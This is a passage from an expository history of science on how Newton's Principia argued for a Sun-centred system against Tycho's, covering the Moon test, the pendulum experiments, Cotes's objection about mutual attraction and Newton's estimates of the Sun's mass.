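Newton did not know whether the whole planetary system was moving through space, but the law about steady motion meant that this did not matter. If the two bodies in the example also drift sideways at 3 units a second, the same amount is added to each velocity, so the changes in velocity and the forces that cause them stay the same. The centre of mass also keeps the same position relative to the bodies.

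In the *Principia* Newton assumed that the centre of the system is at rest, and he labelled this a hypothesis in every edition. DiSalle thinks Newton had no physical reason to prefer rest to steady motion. George Berkeley objected in 1721 that the theory did not need the idea of absolute rest. He was right, but his objection does not affect the argument for a Sun-centred system, which needs only the positions of the bodies relative to their centre of mass.

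A Tychonist might hope to shelter behind the same law. If nobody can tell rest from steady motion, why not take the Earth to be at rest? The trouble is that the Earth's yearly motion is not steady. Converting the Sun-centred map into the Tychonic one means subtracting the Earth's velocity from every body, and that velocity turns through a full circle in a year. The subtraction leaves the directions between the bodies alone, but it gives each of them an extra acceleration, a continual change of velocity, that no pull within the system explains. (Another of Newton's corollaries, the sixth, covers a system whose parts all accelerate alike, and about 1690 he considered what it might do for Tycho.)

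The German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz would not have accepted this. He held that any body can equally well be treated as at rest, so neither Copernicus's system nor Ptolemy's can be true, though Copernicus's may be simpler. This principle fits the table of positions perfectly, but it fits badly with the law of inertia, which he also accepted, because that law treats steady motion in a straight line differently from motion in a curve.

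In the enlarged tract Newton gave an example of a turning motion that can be detected. As the Earth spins, the top of a tall building moves eastward slightly faster than its foot, so a falling weight should land a little east of the point directly below. For a 50-metre tower at London's latitude the shift is only about 5 millimetres. Newton had suggested the test to Hooke, and he reports that Hooke tried it three times and always found a shift to the east and south. Three trials are weak evidence for such a small effect. They also tested the Earth's daily spin, which some of Tycho's followers were willing to accept.

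### What Newton meant by "a priori"

DiSalle, in *Newton on the relativity of motion and the method of mathematical physics*, suggests that Newton used *a priori* to describe a proof from what is already established, namely the laws of motion and astronomical facts. Newton cannot have meant what philosophers mean by the term today, a claim that someone can know without experience, such as a theorem of arithmetic, because he appeals to the actual positions of the planets in his next sentence. DiSalle's reading is a conjecture about one phrase in a manuscript, but it fits the surrounding sentences.

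DiSalle contrasts such a proof with the argument of Descartes' followers, who chose the Sun-centred arrangement because they thought it made the more believable machine. A Tychonist could answer them by devising a better machine, or by doubting that nature has to work in ways we find easy to picture. Newton began with the forces between bodies and calculated where the centre of mass must be. Preferring a different mechanism was no longer a sufficient reply. Anyone who disliked the result had to find a mistake in the laws, the masses or the assumption that the planets act on one another. There was still plenty to dispute in 1685, particularly for a Cartesian who did not believe in attraction.

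### Orbits too complicated to calculate

Immediately after announcing his proof, Newton acknowledged that the Sun's motion about the centre of mass means the force on a planet does not always point to one fixed place. The planets therefore do not move in exact ellipses, and no planet follows the same path twice. Each path depends on the motions of all the planets and on their pulls on one another. Newton wrote that taking account of all these causes at once and reducing them to exact laws "exceeds, if I am not mistaken, the force of any human mind".

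Newton recommended treating the ellipse as a planet's average path, ignoring small irregularities. Astronomers usually fitted an ellipse to three observations, and he warned that each set of three would give a slightly different ellipse because each would include some of the irregularities. He advised combining as many observations as possible so that the irregularities would balance out. Kepler's first rule had become an approximation, but this did not weaken the case against Tycho, which required only the rough position of the centre of mass.

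Smith suggests in *Newtonian Relativity* that the discovery about the centre of mass drove Newton to expand nine pages into the 510 of the *Principia*. Ball gives more of the credit to Halley's urging, as Newton did in his preface. Newton was certainly working hard that winter, since he wrote to the Royal Society's secretary in February 1685 that examining several things had taken more time than he expected, "and a great deal of it to no purpose".

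### The 1685 draft against Tycho

In the late spring and summer of 1685 Newton drafted a "System of the World" in a popular style, intending it as the conclusion of his book. In it he argued directly against Tycho's system. He observed that the planets keep to regular orbits round the Sun and sweep out equal areas about it, as nearly as anyone can tell. A strong pull on the Sun that did not act equally on the planets would disrupt those orbits. He set aside any force that moves the Sun and all the planets together, since it would not visibly change their arrangement. He concluded that nothing else pulls the Sun very hard and that it is nearly at rest in the middle.

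He then supposed that the Sun goes round the Earth and carries the planets with it. In that case, the Earth would have to attract the Sun "with a great force" but have no noticeable effect on the planets that circle the Sun.

Figures that both sides accepted for Venus show how large the conflict is. The unit here is the acceleration that would hold the Sun on a yearly circle round the Earth. Venus circles the Sun in 0.615 years at 0.723 of the Earth–Sun distance, which requires an acceleration towards the Sun of 0.723/0.615², or about 1.9 units. When Venus passes between the Earth and the Sun, it is 0.277 of that distance from the Earth. If the Earth's pull follows the inverse-square rule and is strong enough to hold the Sun, it would then give Venus an acceleration of 1/0.277², or about 13 units. That is nearly seven times the acceleration towards the Sun, so Venus could not go on circling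 the Sun. Venus does circle the Sun, so the Earth's pull on the Sun must be far too weak to carry the Sun round.

A Tychonist could still object that the Earth might attract the Sun but not Venus, as a magnet attracts iron but not wood. Newton's argument works only if the Earth's pull acts on every body, and in the draft he relied on a theory of gravitation that a Tychonist had not yet accepted.

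Hardly anyone could have read either of these arguments at the time. Ball first printed the "a priori" passage in 1893. The draft was published in London in 1728, the year after Newton's death, as *A treatise of the system of the world*, and its passage against Tycho is not in the *Principia*. Newton did give a popular account of his third book in his Cambridge lectures of 1687, which the undergraduate Roger Cotes copied out in 1700. The Royal Society nevertheless expected a proof about the Earth's motion before the book was printed. When it received the manuscript of Book 1 in April 1686, it credited Newton in its minutes with "a mathematical demonstration of the Copernican hypothesis as proposed by Kepler", although Book 1 is about forces and motion in general and the real planets are treated later.

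## 1687: Universal gravitation derived from motions both sides accepted

Newton turned to the real planets in Book 3 of the *Principia*. He drafted it in a popular style in 1685, then rewrote it as a chain of mathematical propositions. He explains in its introduction that readers who had not mastered his principles would miss the force of the conclusions and cling to their old prejudices, and he wanted to avoid the resulting disputes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he dropped the popular version when Hooke claimed priority for the inverse-square law.

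The first seven propositions lead to universal gravitation, the law that every body attracts every other. Doubling the mass of either body doubles the force, and doubling the distance between the two cuts it to a quarter. Newton began with regularities that a follower of Tycho could accept, without assuming that the Earth moves.

### The phenomena

In the later editions Newton called these regularities "phenomena", and there are six of them:

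1. Jupiter's moons obey the area law and the harmonic rule round Jupiter.
2. Saturn's moons obey both rules round Saturn.
3. Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn go round the Sun.
4. The periods of these five planets, and the period of either the Sun round the Earth or the Earth round the Sun, fit the harmonic rule for distances from the Sun.
5. The planets obey the area law round the Sun, but not round the Earth.
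6. The Moon obeys the area law round the Earth, apart from small errors.

In 1687 Newton called his starting points "hypotheses". There were nine, and the last five were astronomical, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the philosopher William Harper's book on Newton's method. In 1713 Newton renamed those five "phenomena" and added Saturn's moons to the set. The new name suited them better, because they describe only how bodies move relative to one another. In *From the Phenomena of Motions to the Forces of Nature* (1991), the philosopher Howard Stein points out that Newton describes each group of orbits as it would look if its central body and the stars were at rest, and so avoids any claim about which bodies are truly moving.

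A Tychonist had little to object to in these phenomena. The third was Tycho's own arrangement, and the figures for Saturn's moons came from Cassini, who was a Tychonist. Newton took most care over the fourth phenomenon. He remarked in *The Mathematical Principles* that the periods and the sizes of the orbits are the same whether the Sun circles the Earth or the Earth circles the Sun. He then compared the distances that Kepler and Boulliau had worked out from observations with those that the harmonic rule requires. The table gives his figures, rounded, in units of the Earth–Sun distance.

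| | Period in days | Distance, Kepler | Distance, Boulliau | Distance by the harmonic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn | 10,759.3 | 9.510 | 9.542 | 9.540 |
| Jupiter | 4,332.5 | 5.197 | 5.225 | 5.201 |
| Mars | 687.0 | 1.524 | 1.524 | 1.524 |
| Earth or Sun | 365.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Venus | 224.6 | 0.724 | 0.724 | 0.723 |
| Mercury | 88.0 | 0.388 | 0.386 | 0.387 |

A Tychonist could accept every number in the table, including the row for the Earth or Sun, but would have to regard that row's fit as a coincidence. The harmonic rule gives no reason why bodies with different centres should follow one pattern.

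The evidence from Jupiter's moons improved between editions. By 1726 Newton had telescopic measurements by the English astronomer James Pound. Only the figures for the two outer moons, Ganymede and Callisto, test the harmonic rule, because Newton calculated the distances of the inner two from their periods. Callisto is 1.759 times as far from Jupiter as Ganymede and takes 2.333 times as long to orbit. The cube of the first number and the square of the second are both 5.44, as the rule requires.

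The phenomena hold only approximately, but that was enough for Newton because he had shown in Book 1 that the results he was about to use still hold approximately when the motions only roughly fit the rules. Kepler's ellipse is not among the phenomena. The orbits are so nearly circular that a slightly wrong ellipse would also have fitted the observations, and it might have implied a different force.

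### From areas and periods to an inverse-square force

Proposition 1 concerns Jupiter's moons. Newton found the direction of the force on them from the area law, with a proof that uses only triangles. The proof takes any fixed point S and divides a body's motion into short, equal intervals of time.

1. With no force on it, the body goes from A to B in one interval and would go on to c in the next, along the same straight line and over the same distance. The triangles SAB and SBc have equal bases and the same height, so their areas are equal.
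2. Suppose that at B the body receives a sudden pull straight towards S. It arrives at C instead of c, and the shift from c to C is parallel to the line SB.
3. The triangles SBc and SBC share the side SB, and C is just as far from that side as c is. Their areas are therefore equal, and the pull has not changed the area swept out.
4. A pull in any other direction would carry the body nearer to the line SB or farther from it, and the area would change.

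As the intervals become shorter, the jerky path becomes a smooth curve and the separate pulls become a continuous force. A body that sweeps out equal areas about S in equal times is therefore under a force that points towards S (or directly away from it, which would bend the path the other way). If the area swept in each interval grew, the force would have to be tilted forward, in the direction of motion, or backward if the area shrank. The proof holds for a force of any strength.

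The point S must not be accelerating, but Jupiter accelerates in both Tycho's system and Copernicus's. Newton could ignore this because whatever accelerates Jupiter accelerates its moons almost equally, and by his Corollary 6 a shared acceleration does not disturb the moons' motions around the planet.

Newton used the harmonic rule to find how the force changes with distance. A body on a circle of radius R, with period T, has an acceleration towards the centre proportional to R/T². If T² is proportional to R³, the acceleration is proportional to R/R³, or 1/R². With Pound's figures, Callisto's acceleration towards Jupiter is 1.759/5.44, or 0.323, of Ganymede's, and 1/1.759² is also 0.323. A different rule for the periods would have meant a different force law; if the periods had been proportional to the distances, for example, doubling the distance would only have halved the force.

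In Proposition 2 Newton applied the same reasoning to the planets and the Sun. The fit is looser there because the planets do not move in perfect circles at steady speeds, so he added a more sensitive test. He had proved that the point of a nearly circular orbit farthest from the Sun stays fixed among the stars only if the force follows the inverse-square law. If the force falls off more steeply, that point moves forward slightly with each orbit, and if it falls off less steeply, the point moves backward.

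If the Sun's force weakened as the distance to the power 2.01 instead of 2, the point where a planet is farthest from the Sun would advance about 1.8 degrees per circuit. Mercury makes some 415 circuits in a century, so its orbit would rotate fully more than twice in that time. Astronomers had seen no such rotation, although they had not settled whether the orbits turned very slowly. This test applies to each orbit separately, so Newton still needed the harmonic rule to show that all the planets respond to a single force centred on the Sun.

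Proposition 3, on the Moon, is less secure. The area law shows that the force on the Moon points towards the Earth. But the Earth has only one moon, so Newton could not compare periods, and the far point of the Moon's orbit moves by 3 degrees 3 minutes per circuit. By Newton's theorem, the force would then fall off as the distance to the power 2 4/243, or about 2.016. He attributed the excess to the Sun, which he said reduces the Earth's pull on the Moon by one part in 178.7. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that reduction is twice the correct value, which Newton himself gives later in Book 3. He never managed to account for all of the motion. The inverse-square law was still partly a conjecture for the Moon, and the next proposition gave better evidence for it.

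### The Moon test

In Proposition 4 Newton asked whether the force on the Moon is the same one that makes stones fall. To find out, he calculated how fast the Moon would fall if it were near the ground, taking its actual distance to be 60 Earth radii. He measured in Paris feet, each about 32.5 centimetres.

1. French surveyors had found the Earth's circumference to be 123,249,600 feet. The Moon's orbit is 60 times as long, or 7,394,976,000 feet.
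2. The Moon takes 27 days, 7 hours and 43 minutes to go round, which is 39,343 minutes. It therefore travels about 187,960 feet in a minute.
3. Without a force it would go straight on. For a short arc, the distance it falls below that straight line is the square of the arc divided by the width of the orbit. The orbit is about 2,353,900,000 feet wide, so the Moon falls 187,960²/2,353,900,000, or 15.01 feet, in a minute.
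4. At the Earth's surface, a body is 60 times closer to the Earth's centre. An inverse-square force would be 60 × 60, or 3,600, times as strong there, and in a minute the body would fall 3,600 times as far.
5. The distance a body falls from rest grows with the square of the time. A second is a sixtieth of a minute, so in one second the body would fall 1/3,600 of the distance in step 4, which is again about 15 feet.

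Huygens had already used a pendulum to measure how fast bodies fall at Paris, and Smeenk and Schliesser, in *Newton's Principia*, describe the result as accurate to four significant figures. A pendulum that takes one second for each swing is 3.059 Paris feet long there. Huygens had proved that a body falls, in the time of one swing, half the pendulum's length multiplied by π², which comes to 15.10 feet. The Moon would fall at the same rate as any other body if it were brought down to the ground.

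Newton's published figures agree even more closely, at 15.093 feet for the Moon and 15.096 for the stone, partly because of choices he made. He increased the Moon's fall slightly to allow for the Sun, using a correction twice the proper size, and he picked a round 60 Earth radii from several estimates of the Moon's distance. Harper, in a chapter of *The Cambridge Companion to Newton*, edited by Cohen and Smith, repeats the calculation without the correction and with all six distances Newton thought credible. He gets 15.04 ± 0.43 feet. Huygens's value is well inside that range, so the test succeeds without Newton's adjustments, but only to a precision of about three per cent.

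The test fails if one uses Tycho's own distance for the Moon, 56½ Earth radii. The predicted fall depends on the cube of the distance, so it would be only 12.5 feet in a second. Newton replied that Tycho had wrongly supposed that the air bends light from the Sun and Moon more than light from the stars, by four or five minutes of arc near the horizon, and that this had distorted his measurement. Newton's correction raised the distance to about 60½ radii. A Tychonist therefore had to give up Tycho's distance for the Moon, but could still hold that the Earth stands still. Newton remarked that the calculation itself assumes a stationary Earth, and that the distance would be 60½ radii if the Earth and Moon both circled their common centre of mass.

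Two equal accelerations do not have to come from one force. To identify them, Newton used the first two of his rules of reasoning, which he had printed among the hypotheses in 1687 and renamed in 1713:

- **Rule 1.** We should admit no more causes of natural things than are both true and sufficient to explain what we observe.
- **Rule 2.** We should therefore, as far as possible, assign the same causes to the same effects.

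Newton's examples for Rule 2 include breathing in people and animals, and the fall of stones in Europe and America. He also asked his readers to imagine a tiny moon circling the Earth just above the highest mountains. If it stopped, it would drop exactly as a stone does. If the force that had held it in orbit were something other than weight, both forces would act on it and it would fall twice as far as a stone, about 30 feet in the first second.

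The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks what justifies these rules. If we know them independently of experience, Newton was not relying on experience alone, and if we learn them from experience, he should have given the evidence. Harper defends the rules by noting that the Moon's orbit and Huygens's pendulum give matching measurements of one quantity. The reviewer objects that they count as measurements of one quantity only after we have applied the rules. This criticism is fair, but a sceptic who rejects Rule 2 here must believe in two forces that both point to the Earth's centre and match within a few per cent, one of which acts on the Moon but not on stones and the other on stones but not on the Moon.

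Stein explains that treating the pull on the Moon and ordinary weight as the same force let Newton extend the inverse-square law to weight. Astronomers already had reason to think the pull on the Moon followed this law, but nobody had reason to think weight did. Proposition 4 implied that a stone should weigh less on a mountain, and a quarter as much at twice the distance from the Earth's centre. Huygens and Leibniz, who both rejected universal gravitation, accepted this as a great discovery.

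Newton then used Rule 2 to extend the result in Proposition 5. If weight keeps the Moon in orbit round the Earth, it also keeps Jupiter's moons in orbit round Jupiter, Saturn's round Saturn and the planets round the Sun. He supposed that Venus, Mercury and Mars attract bodies too, because they are "bodies of the same sort". This inference was weaker, since no one had observed a moon orbiting any of them or anything falling towards them.

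### Pendulums of gold and wood

A Tychonist could still answer Newton's 1685 argument about Venus by comparing the Earth to a magnet, which pulls only some kinds of matter. Newton countered much of this reply in Proposition 6, where he argued that gravity acts on every kind of matter in exact proportion to its mass.

Newton made two round wooden boxes of the same size and hung them on threads 11 feet long. He filled one with wood and put an equal weight of gold at the centre of the other. Because the boxes had the same shape, the air slowed them equally. He set them swinging side by side to see whether they stayed in step. He repeated the trial with silver, lead, glass, sand, salt, water and wheat.

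Weight drives a pendulum, while mass resists the change of motion. If gold had more weight for its mass than wood has, its pendulum would swing faster. An excess of one part in a thousand would shorten the time of each swing by one part in two thousand, so after 200 complete swings, or about twelve minutes, the two pendulums would be a tenth of a swing apart. Newton said he could have detected a difference of less than a thousandth, and he found none.

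For bodies beyond the Earth, Newton returned to the orbits. The Moon test shows that the Moon falls as a stone would at the same distance, though only to within about three per cent. Jupiter's moons, whatever they are made of, all fit one inverse-square law. Newton also calculated that if the Sun's pull per unit mass were one part in a thousand stronger on a moon of Jupiter than on Jupiter itself, the centre of the moon's orbit would shift by 1/2,000 of Jupiter's distance from the Sun, or a fifth of the distance from Jupiter to Callisto. Astronomers could not have missed so large a shift, and they saw the orbits centred on Jupiter.

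Newton noted that a magnet's pull, unlike gravity, acts strongly on some bodies and not at all on most, can increase or decrease in power, and weakens roughly with the cube of the distance.

To get from the bodies he had tested to all bodies, Newton needed a further assumption, and he changed it between editions. In 1687 it was that any body can be transformed, by degrees, into a body of any other kind. If there were a weightless ether, some of it could gradually turn into something heavy without any change in the quantity of matter. Weight would then depend on a body's form, and Newton took his experiments to show that it does not. In 1713 he replaced this hypothesis with a rule:

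- **Rule 3.** If a quality cannot be increased or diminished, and belongs to all the bodies on which we can experiment, we should take it to belong to all bodies whatsoever.

A body's weight decreases as it moves away from the Earth, so weight itself does not seem to meet the rule's condition. Harper, in Cohen and Smith, takes the constant quality to be the ratio of weight to mass, which is the same for all bodies at the same distance. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks Newton's main target was the vortex theory, in which a weightless, swirling fluid presses other bodies down.

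Newton claimed that the case for universal gravity was stronger than the case that all bodies are impenetrable, since nobody had tested whether a planet is impenetrable. Biener and Smeenk, in *Cotes' Queries*, observe that Newton never says how many instances such a generalisation needs. His evidence covered nine materials, the planets, the Moon and a few other moons, but not the Sun, whose response to gravity a Tychonist would dispute.

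### The third law makes the attraction mutual

Up to this point Newton had shown only that planets fall towards the Sun and moons towards their planets. In a corollary to Proposition 5, he argued that all attraction is mutual by the third law, so Jupiter is also pulled towards its moons, the Earth towards the Moon, and the Sun towards all the planets.

In Proposition 7, Newton used the same idea to relate a body's mass to how strongly it attracts other bodies. Let two bodies have masses m₁ and m₂. At the distance between them, the first gives any other body an acceleration a₁ and the second an acceleration a₂.

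1. The force on the second body is its mass times its acceleration, m₂a₁.
2. The force on the first body is m₁a₂.
3. By the third law these forces are equal, so m₂a₁ = m₁a₂, and therefore a₁/a₂ = m₁/m₂.

A body with ten times the mass attracts ten times as strongly. Together with the inverse-square law, this makes the force between two bodies proportional to m₁m₂/d², where d is the distance between them.

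Newton then applied the argument to the parts of a planet. Every other planet attracts each stone in it, in proportion to the stone's mass. By the third law, each stone attracts the other planets in return. A planet's attraction is therefore the sum of the attractions of all its parts, and all matter attracts other matter. Newton expected readers to object that stones do not visibly attract one another, and replied that such forces are far too weak to notice. By modern figures, a one-tonne ball attracts something a metre from its centre about 150 million times more weakly than the Earth does.

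Newton stopped being neutral between Copernicus and Tycho somewhere in these pages, though Stein finds the exact place "strangely hard to determine". In Proposition 6 Newton writes that the weights of the Earth and Moon towards the Sun are either nothing or exactly proportional to their masses, and then adds, "But some they are", meaning that they do have weight towards the Sun. He cites two corollaries to Proposition 5 as his reason, one of which applies the third law to attraction. A Tychonist who had agreed to everything so far would want to examine that corollary closely.

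### Cotes and the invisible hand

The best objection to the argument for universal gravitation came from a supporter of Newton, Roger Cotes, who was editing the second edition of the Principia in 1713. He was planning a preface that would include a short, popular version of the argument. He accepted the inverse-square force and the Moon test, but he could not accept the claim that all attraction is mutual.

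Cotes asked Newton to imagine two globes on a table, one at rest and the other pushed towards it by an "invisible Hand". A bystander who cannot see the hand will say that the resting globe attracts the moving one, but he would be wrong to conclude from the third law that the resting globe must also move towards the other. Cotes thought Newton had tacitly assumed that the attractive force resides in the central body. He wrote that until Newton cleared this up, he would not undertake to answer anyone who accused Newton of inventing hypotheses.

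When a hand pushes one globe towards another, the globe pushes back on the hand with an equal and opposite force, as Newton's third law requires, and the other globe is not involved. In the same way, if an unseen fluid pushes Jupiter towards the Sun, Jupiter may push back on the fluid and leave the Sun undisturbed.

Newton first defended the third law. If one body attracted another more strongly than the other attracted it, the pair would speed off together to infinity with no outside force acting on them, which contradicts experience and the law of inertia. He added to the *Principia* a similar argument that if two parts of the Earth did not press on each other equally, the whole Earth would accelerate through space. Biener and Smeenk judge that this reply missed the point, because Cotes had asked which body the equal and opposite force acts on, not whether such a force always exists.

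Newton's other reply was about method. He told Cotes that the laws of motion are not hypotheses, because we derive them from phenomena and make them general by induction, and that a legitimate objection to them must come from some experiment or observation. It is not enough to say that a contrary phenomenon might happen. In 1726 he turned this into a rule:

- **Rule 4.** We should regard propositions that we have gathered from phenomena by induction as exactly or very nearly true, whatever contrary hypotheses people may imagine, until other phenomena make them more exact or show exceptions.

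Under this rule, the invisible hand does not count as an objection until someone detects it. The rule is sensible for research, and it kept the conclusion open to correction, but it does not prove that the Sun is pulled. A follower of Descartes could reply that Newton had not detected a pull on the Sun either.

Stein, in his chapter in Cohen and Smith, says that Newton's use of the third law is crucial to the argument and "involves a risky assumption". He also explains why Newton may not have felt the risk. In the popular draft, Newton had insisted that the Sun and Jupiter attract each other through a single action rather than two separate ones, as the tightening of one cord draws two bodies together. If gravity works like a cord, one end cannot pull without the other, but Cotes was asking how Newton knew that it does.

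According to Biener and Smeenk, Newton had to assume either that gravity is a direct attraction between the two bodies or that any medium producing it transmits the whole reaction to the central body. Newton had said that his argument did not depend on the cause of gravity, but here it did to some extent. The assumption was reasonable, because the force on each planet points to the Sun and depends on the planet's distance from the Sun, and no other visible body could plausibly receive the reaction. It could also be tested. If the Sun moves in response to the planets, the harmonic rule needs a small correction, but the observations available in 1713 were not good enough to show it.

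The case against Tycho in the *Principia* depends on this assumption in two ways. Newton's theorem that the centre of mass moves steadily holds only if the Sun and planets act on one another and on nothing else. If a fluid absorbs the reaction, their common centre of mass can accelerate. Proposition 7 also depends on the assumption. Without it, an astronomer could measure how strongly the Sun attracts the planets, but could not infer how much matter the Sun contains or find the centre of mass from it.

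A Copernican could make a shorter argument without the third law. Venus's acceleration towards the Sun is 1.9 times the acceleration that would hold the Sun on a yearly circle round the Earth. By the inverse-square law, the Sun's pull at the Earth's distance is 1.9 × 0.723², or 1.0, in the same units. If the Earth falls towards the Sun as Venus does, its fall accounts for all of the yearly motion, and the Sun need not move. This would also explain the fourth row of Newton's table, which is otherwise a coincidence. But a Tychonist would first have to agree that the Earth responds to the Sun as the planets do, and he had always treated the Earth as the exception.

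## 1687: The mass of the Sun and the place of the centre

In 1685 Newton wrote that the centre of mass of the planetary system is always in the Sun or close to it, but he gave no masses to support this. He supplied them in Book 3 of the *Principia*, in the corollaries to Proposition 8. He worked them out by comparing the orbits of bodies around the Sun, Jupiter, Saturn and the Earth, because the size and period of an orbit show how strongly the central body attracts.

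### Why a planet can count as a point

By Proposition 7, a planet's attraction is the sum of the attractions of all its parts. Those parts lie at different distances from an outside body and pull it in slightly different directions, so the total might not follow the inverse-square law even if every part obeys it exactly. Newton admits in *The Mathematical Principles* that he was unsure for a time whether it did. He thought the law might hold well enough at great distances but be badly wrong near a planet's surface.

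His worry was reasonable. If a planet consisted of two equal lumps, each 1 unit from its centre, their joint pull on a body 60 units from the centre, on the line through both lumps, would differ by less than a tenth of one per cent from the pull of the same total mass at the centre. At 2 units from the centre, the joint pull would be more than twice as strong as that of the single mass.

Some of a sphere's matter pulls more strongly than it would from the centre, and some, including the matter off to the sides, pulls less strongly. Newton had proved in Book 1 that these differences cancel exactly if the density is the same at all points equally far from the centre. Two such spheres therefore attract each other as if all the matter of each were at its centre, and Proposition 8 applies this result to the planets. The Moon test also needed it, because that test extends the inverse-square law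 down to the Earth's surface.

### Finding a mass from a satellite

A body moving in a circle of radius R with period T accelerates towards the centre in proportion to R/T², as Jupiter's moons do in Proposition 1. To compare two central bodies, we need the strength of each one's pull at the same distance. Under the inverse-square law, a pull of R/T² at distance R is R² times as strong at distance 1, or R³/T².

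This is the quantity that the harmonic rule says is the same for all the satellites of one body, so any satellite will serve. By Proposition 7, the pull at a fixed distance is proportional to the mass of the body that exerts it. R³/T² is therefore a measure of the central body's mass. (Cotes's objection about the invisible hand applies to this last step.)

Newton used Venus for the Sun, the outermost of Jupiter's four known moons for Jupiter, the moon that Huygens discovered for Saturn, and our own Moon for the Earth. Newton, in *Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, gave only the observations and the results. Two of his eighteenth-century editors, Thomas Le Seur and François Jacquier, wrote out the missing steps. For Jupiter, with the Earth–Sun distance as the unit, they go like this:

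1. Venus is 0.7233 units from the Sun and takes 224.70 days to go round it.
2. Jupiter is 5.201 units from the Sun. For an observer on the Sun, its moon Callisto would never appear more than 8 minutes 16 seconds of arc from the planet. At that distance, the angle corresponds to 0.01251 units, which is the radius of Callisto's orbit. Callisto's period is 16.69 days.
3. The orbit of Venus is therefore 57.8 times as large as Callisto's, and the cube of that number is about 193,400.
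4. Callisto's period is 0.0743 of Venus's, and the square of that is 0.00552.
5. Multiplying the two results gives 1,067, so the Sun has 1,067 times the mass of Jupiter.

By modern measurements, the Sun is 1,047 times as massive as Jupiter. Every distance in the calculations for Jupiter and Saturn is a fraction or multiple of the Earth–Sun distance, so Newton did not have to know that distance in miles or feet.

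### The Sun and the Earth

The Earth is harder, but the formula is the same. If R is the Earth–Sun distance and r the Earth–Moon distance,

Sun's mass / Earth's mass = (R/r)³ × (month/year)².

The month here is the time the Moon takes to return to the same place among the stars.

A Tychonist can use the formula to measure the Sun's pull, even though it seems to treat the Earth as a satellite of the Sun, which he would reject. He can replace the Earth with Venus, which he agrees goes round the Sun, because by the harmonic rule its orbit gives the same R³/T² as the Earth–Sun distance and the year. He doesn't have to assume anything about the Earth's motion, because if the Sun were circling the Earth, Venus would share that motion.

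With modern values, the Sun is 389.2 times as far away as the Moon, and the cube of 389.2 is about 58.9 million. The year is 13.37 months long, and the square of 13.37 is 178.7. Dividing the first result by the second gives about 330,000. (The accepted ratio is 332,900. The Moon has some mass of its own, which this simple calculation leaves out.)

All the inputs are distances between two bodies or periods of one body about another, and these are the same in the Copernican and Tychonic systems. A follower of Tycho who did the calculation would also get 330,000, so Newton was not assuming the Copernican system in order to prove it.

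### The solar parallax and a slip in the last edition

The weak point was the Sun's distance. Astronomers knew the Moon's distance in Earth radii to within a few per cent, but the Sun's much less accurately. They expressed the Sun's distance as the *solar parallax*, the angle that the Earth's radius would span if seen from the Sun. Solar parallax gives the Sun's distance whichever body moves, whereas stellar parallax appears only if the Earth goes round the Sun.

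The true solar parallax is 8.79 seconds of arc, less than a two-hundredth of the Sun's apparent width. The Sun's distance in Earth radii is 206,265 divided by the parallax in seconds, and the calculated ratio of the Sun's mass to the Earth's is proportional to the cube of that distance. Halving the parallax therefore makes this ratio eight times as large. Newton warned his readers that the ratio depends on the cube, and he changed his value for the parallax in every edition.

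| | Solar parallax in seconds of arc | Sun's distance in Earth radii | Sun's mass in Earth masses, by the formula | Newton's printed figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1687 | 20 | 10,300 | 28,000 | 28,700 |
| 1713 | 10 | 20,600 | 224,000 | 227,512 |
| 1726 | 10.5 | 19,600 | 194,000 | 169,282 |
| Modern | 8.79 | 23,500 | 330,000 | |

The fourth column uses a lunar distance of 60.3 Earth radii in every row, the distance Newton's 1726 data imply. The printed figure is within about three per cent of the formula's value in the first two editions, but 13 per cent too low in the last.

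Robert Garisto, an undergraduate at the University of Chicago, noticed the discrepancy in February 1987 while writing a paper for a history of science course. Dean (1987), in *Student finds error in Newton*, reported his explanation that Newton had miscopied a figure from one draft to the next. Garisto thought Newton had probably worked out the right value but never put it into the final text. According to a comment in the online discussion *Can anyone find Newton's calculation error in Principia Book III*, Newton had calculated the Earth's mass for a parallax of 11 seconds, then changed the parallax to 10.5 and forgot to change the mass. A parallax of 11 seconds gives about 168,400, which supports this account.

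Newton's neighbouring figures also support it. In the same proposition he gives the widths of the Sun and the Earth as 10,000 to 109, and the weights of equal bodies at their surfaces as 10,000 to 435. Weight at the surface is proportional to the mass divided by the square of the width, so these figures imply a mass ratio of (10,000/109)² × (10,000/435), or about 193,500. He had evidently redone the surface weights for the new parallax. Garisto suggested that the slip lasted so long partly because anyone who repeated the calculation and got a different answer would assume the mistake was their own.

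### A Sun that is large and fairly light

Newton also compared densities. He found the Earth four times as dense as the Sun, close to the modern ratio of 3.9. This ratio is much more reliable than his figure for the Sun's mass because it does not depend on the solar parallax. If the Sun were twice as far away as assumed, its mass calculated from the orbits would be eight times as great. But it would also have to be twice as wide to look the same size, so its volume would be eight times as great and its density would not change.

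When Kepler argued in 1620 that the smaller Earth should circle the larger Sun, a Tychonist could answer that a huge Sun might be very light. The Sun is indeed only a quarter as dense as the Earth on average, but by Newton's figures for their diameters it has about 770,000 times the Earth's volume, so it is still vastly heavier. Kepler's pattern of small bodies circling large ones now had an explanation based on mass, and size mattered only because it was a fair guide to mass.

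### How large an error would have helped Tycho

The 1687 figure of 28,700 Earth masses is less than a tenth of the true one. Nobody could have known this at the time, but the error does not change the conclusion. At the distance Newton assumed in 1687, the centre of mass of the Sun and the Earth would lie about a third of an Earth radius from the Sun's centre, well inside the Sun, whose radius on the same figures is 48 Earth radii.

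The Sun and the Earth would have equal masses if the Sun were only 5.6 times as far away as the Moon, or some 340 Earth radii. The figure of 5.6 is the cube root of 178.7, which is the square of the number of months in a year. At that distance the Sun's parallax would be about ten minutes of arc, and Tycho could measure angles a tenth of that size.

No astronomer of the period thought the Sun was so near. The smallest estimate in Hooke's list puts it at about 1,100 Earth radii, roughly the distance Tycho accepted. At that distance, the formula gives the Sun only 34 times the Earth's mass. Their centre of mass would be outside the Sun, about 31 Earth radii from the Sun's centre, but more than a thousand Earth radii from the Earth, so the Earth would still do nearly all the moving. A Tychonist therefore could not defend a stationary Earth by disputing the Sun's distance. He had to reject either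 Newton's way of getting masses from orbits or the claim that the Sun and the Earth attract each other.

### The harmonic rule in Tycho's system

The same number appears in another form if we assume Tycho's system, in which the Earth has two satellites, the Moon and the Sun. The harmonic rule should then relate their periods to their distances, as it does for every other body with more than one satellite.

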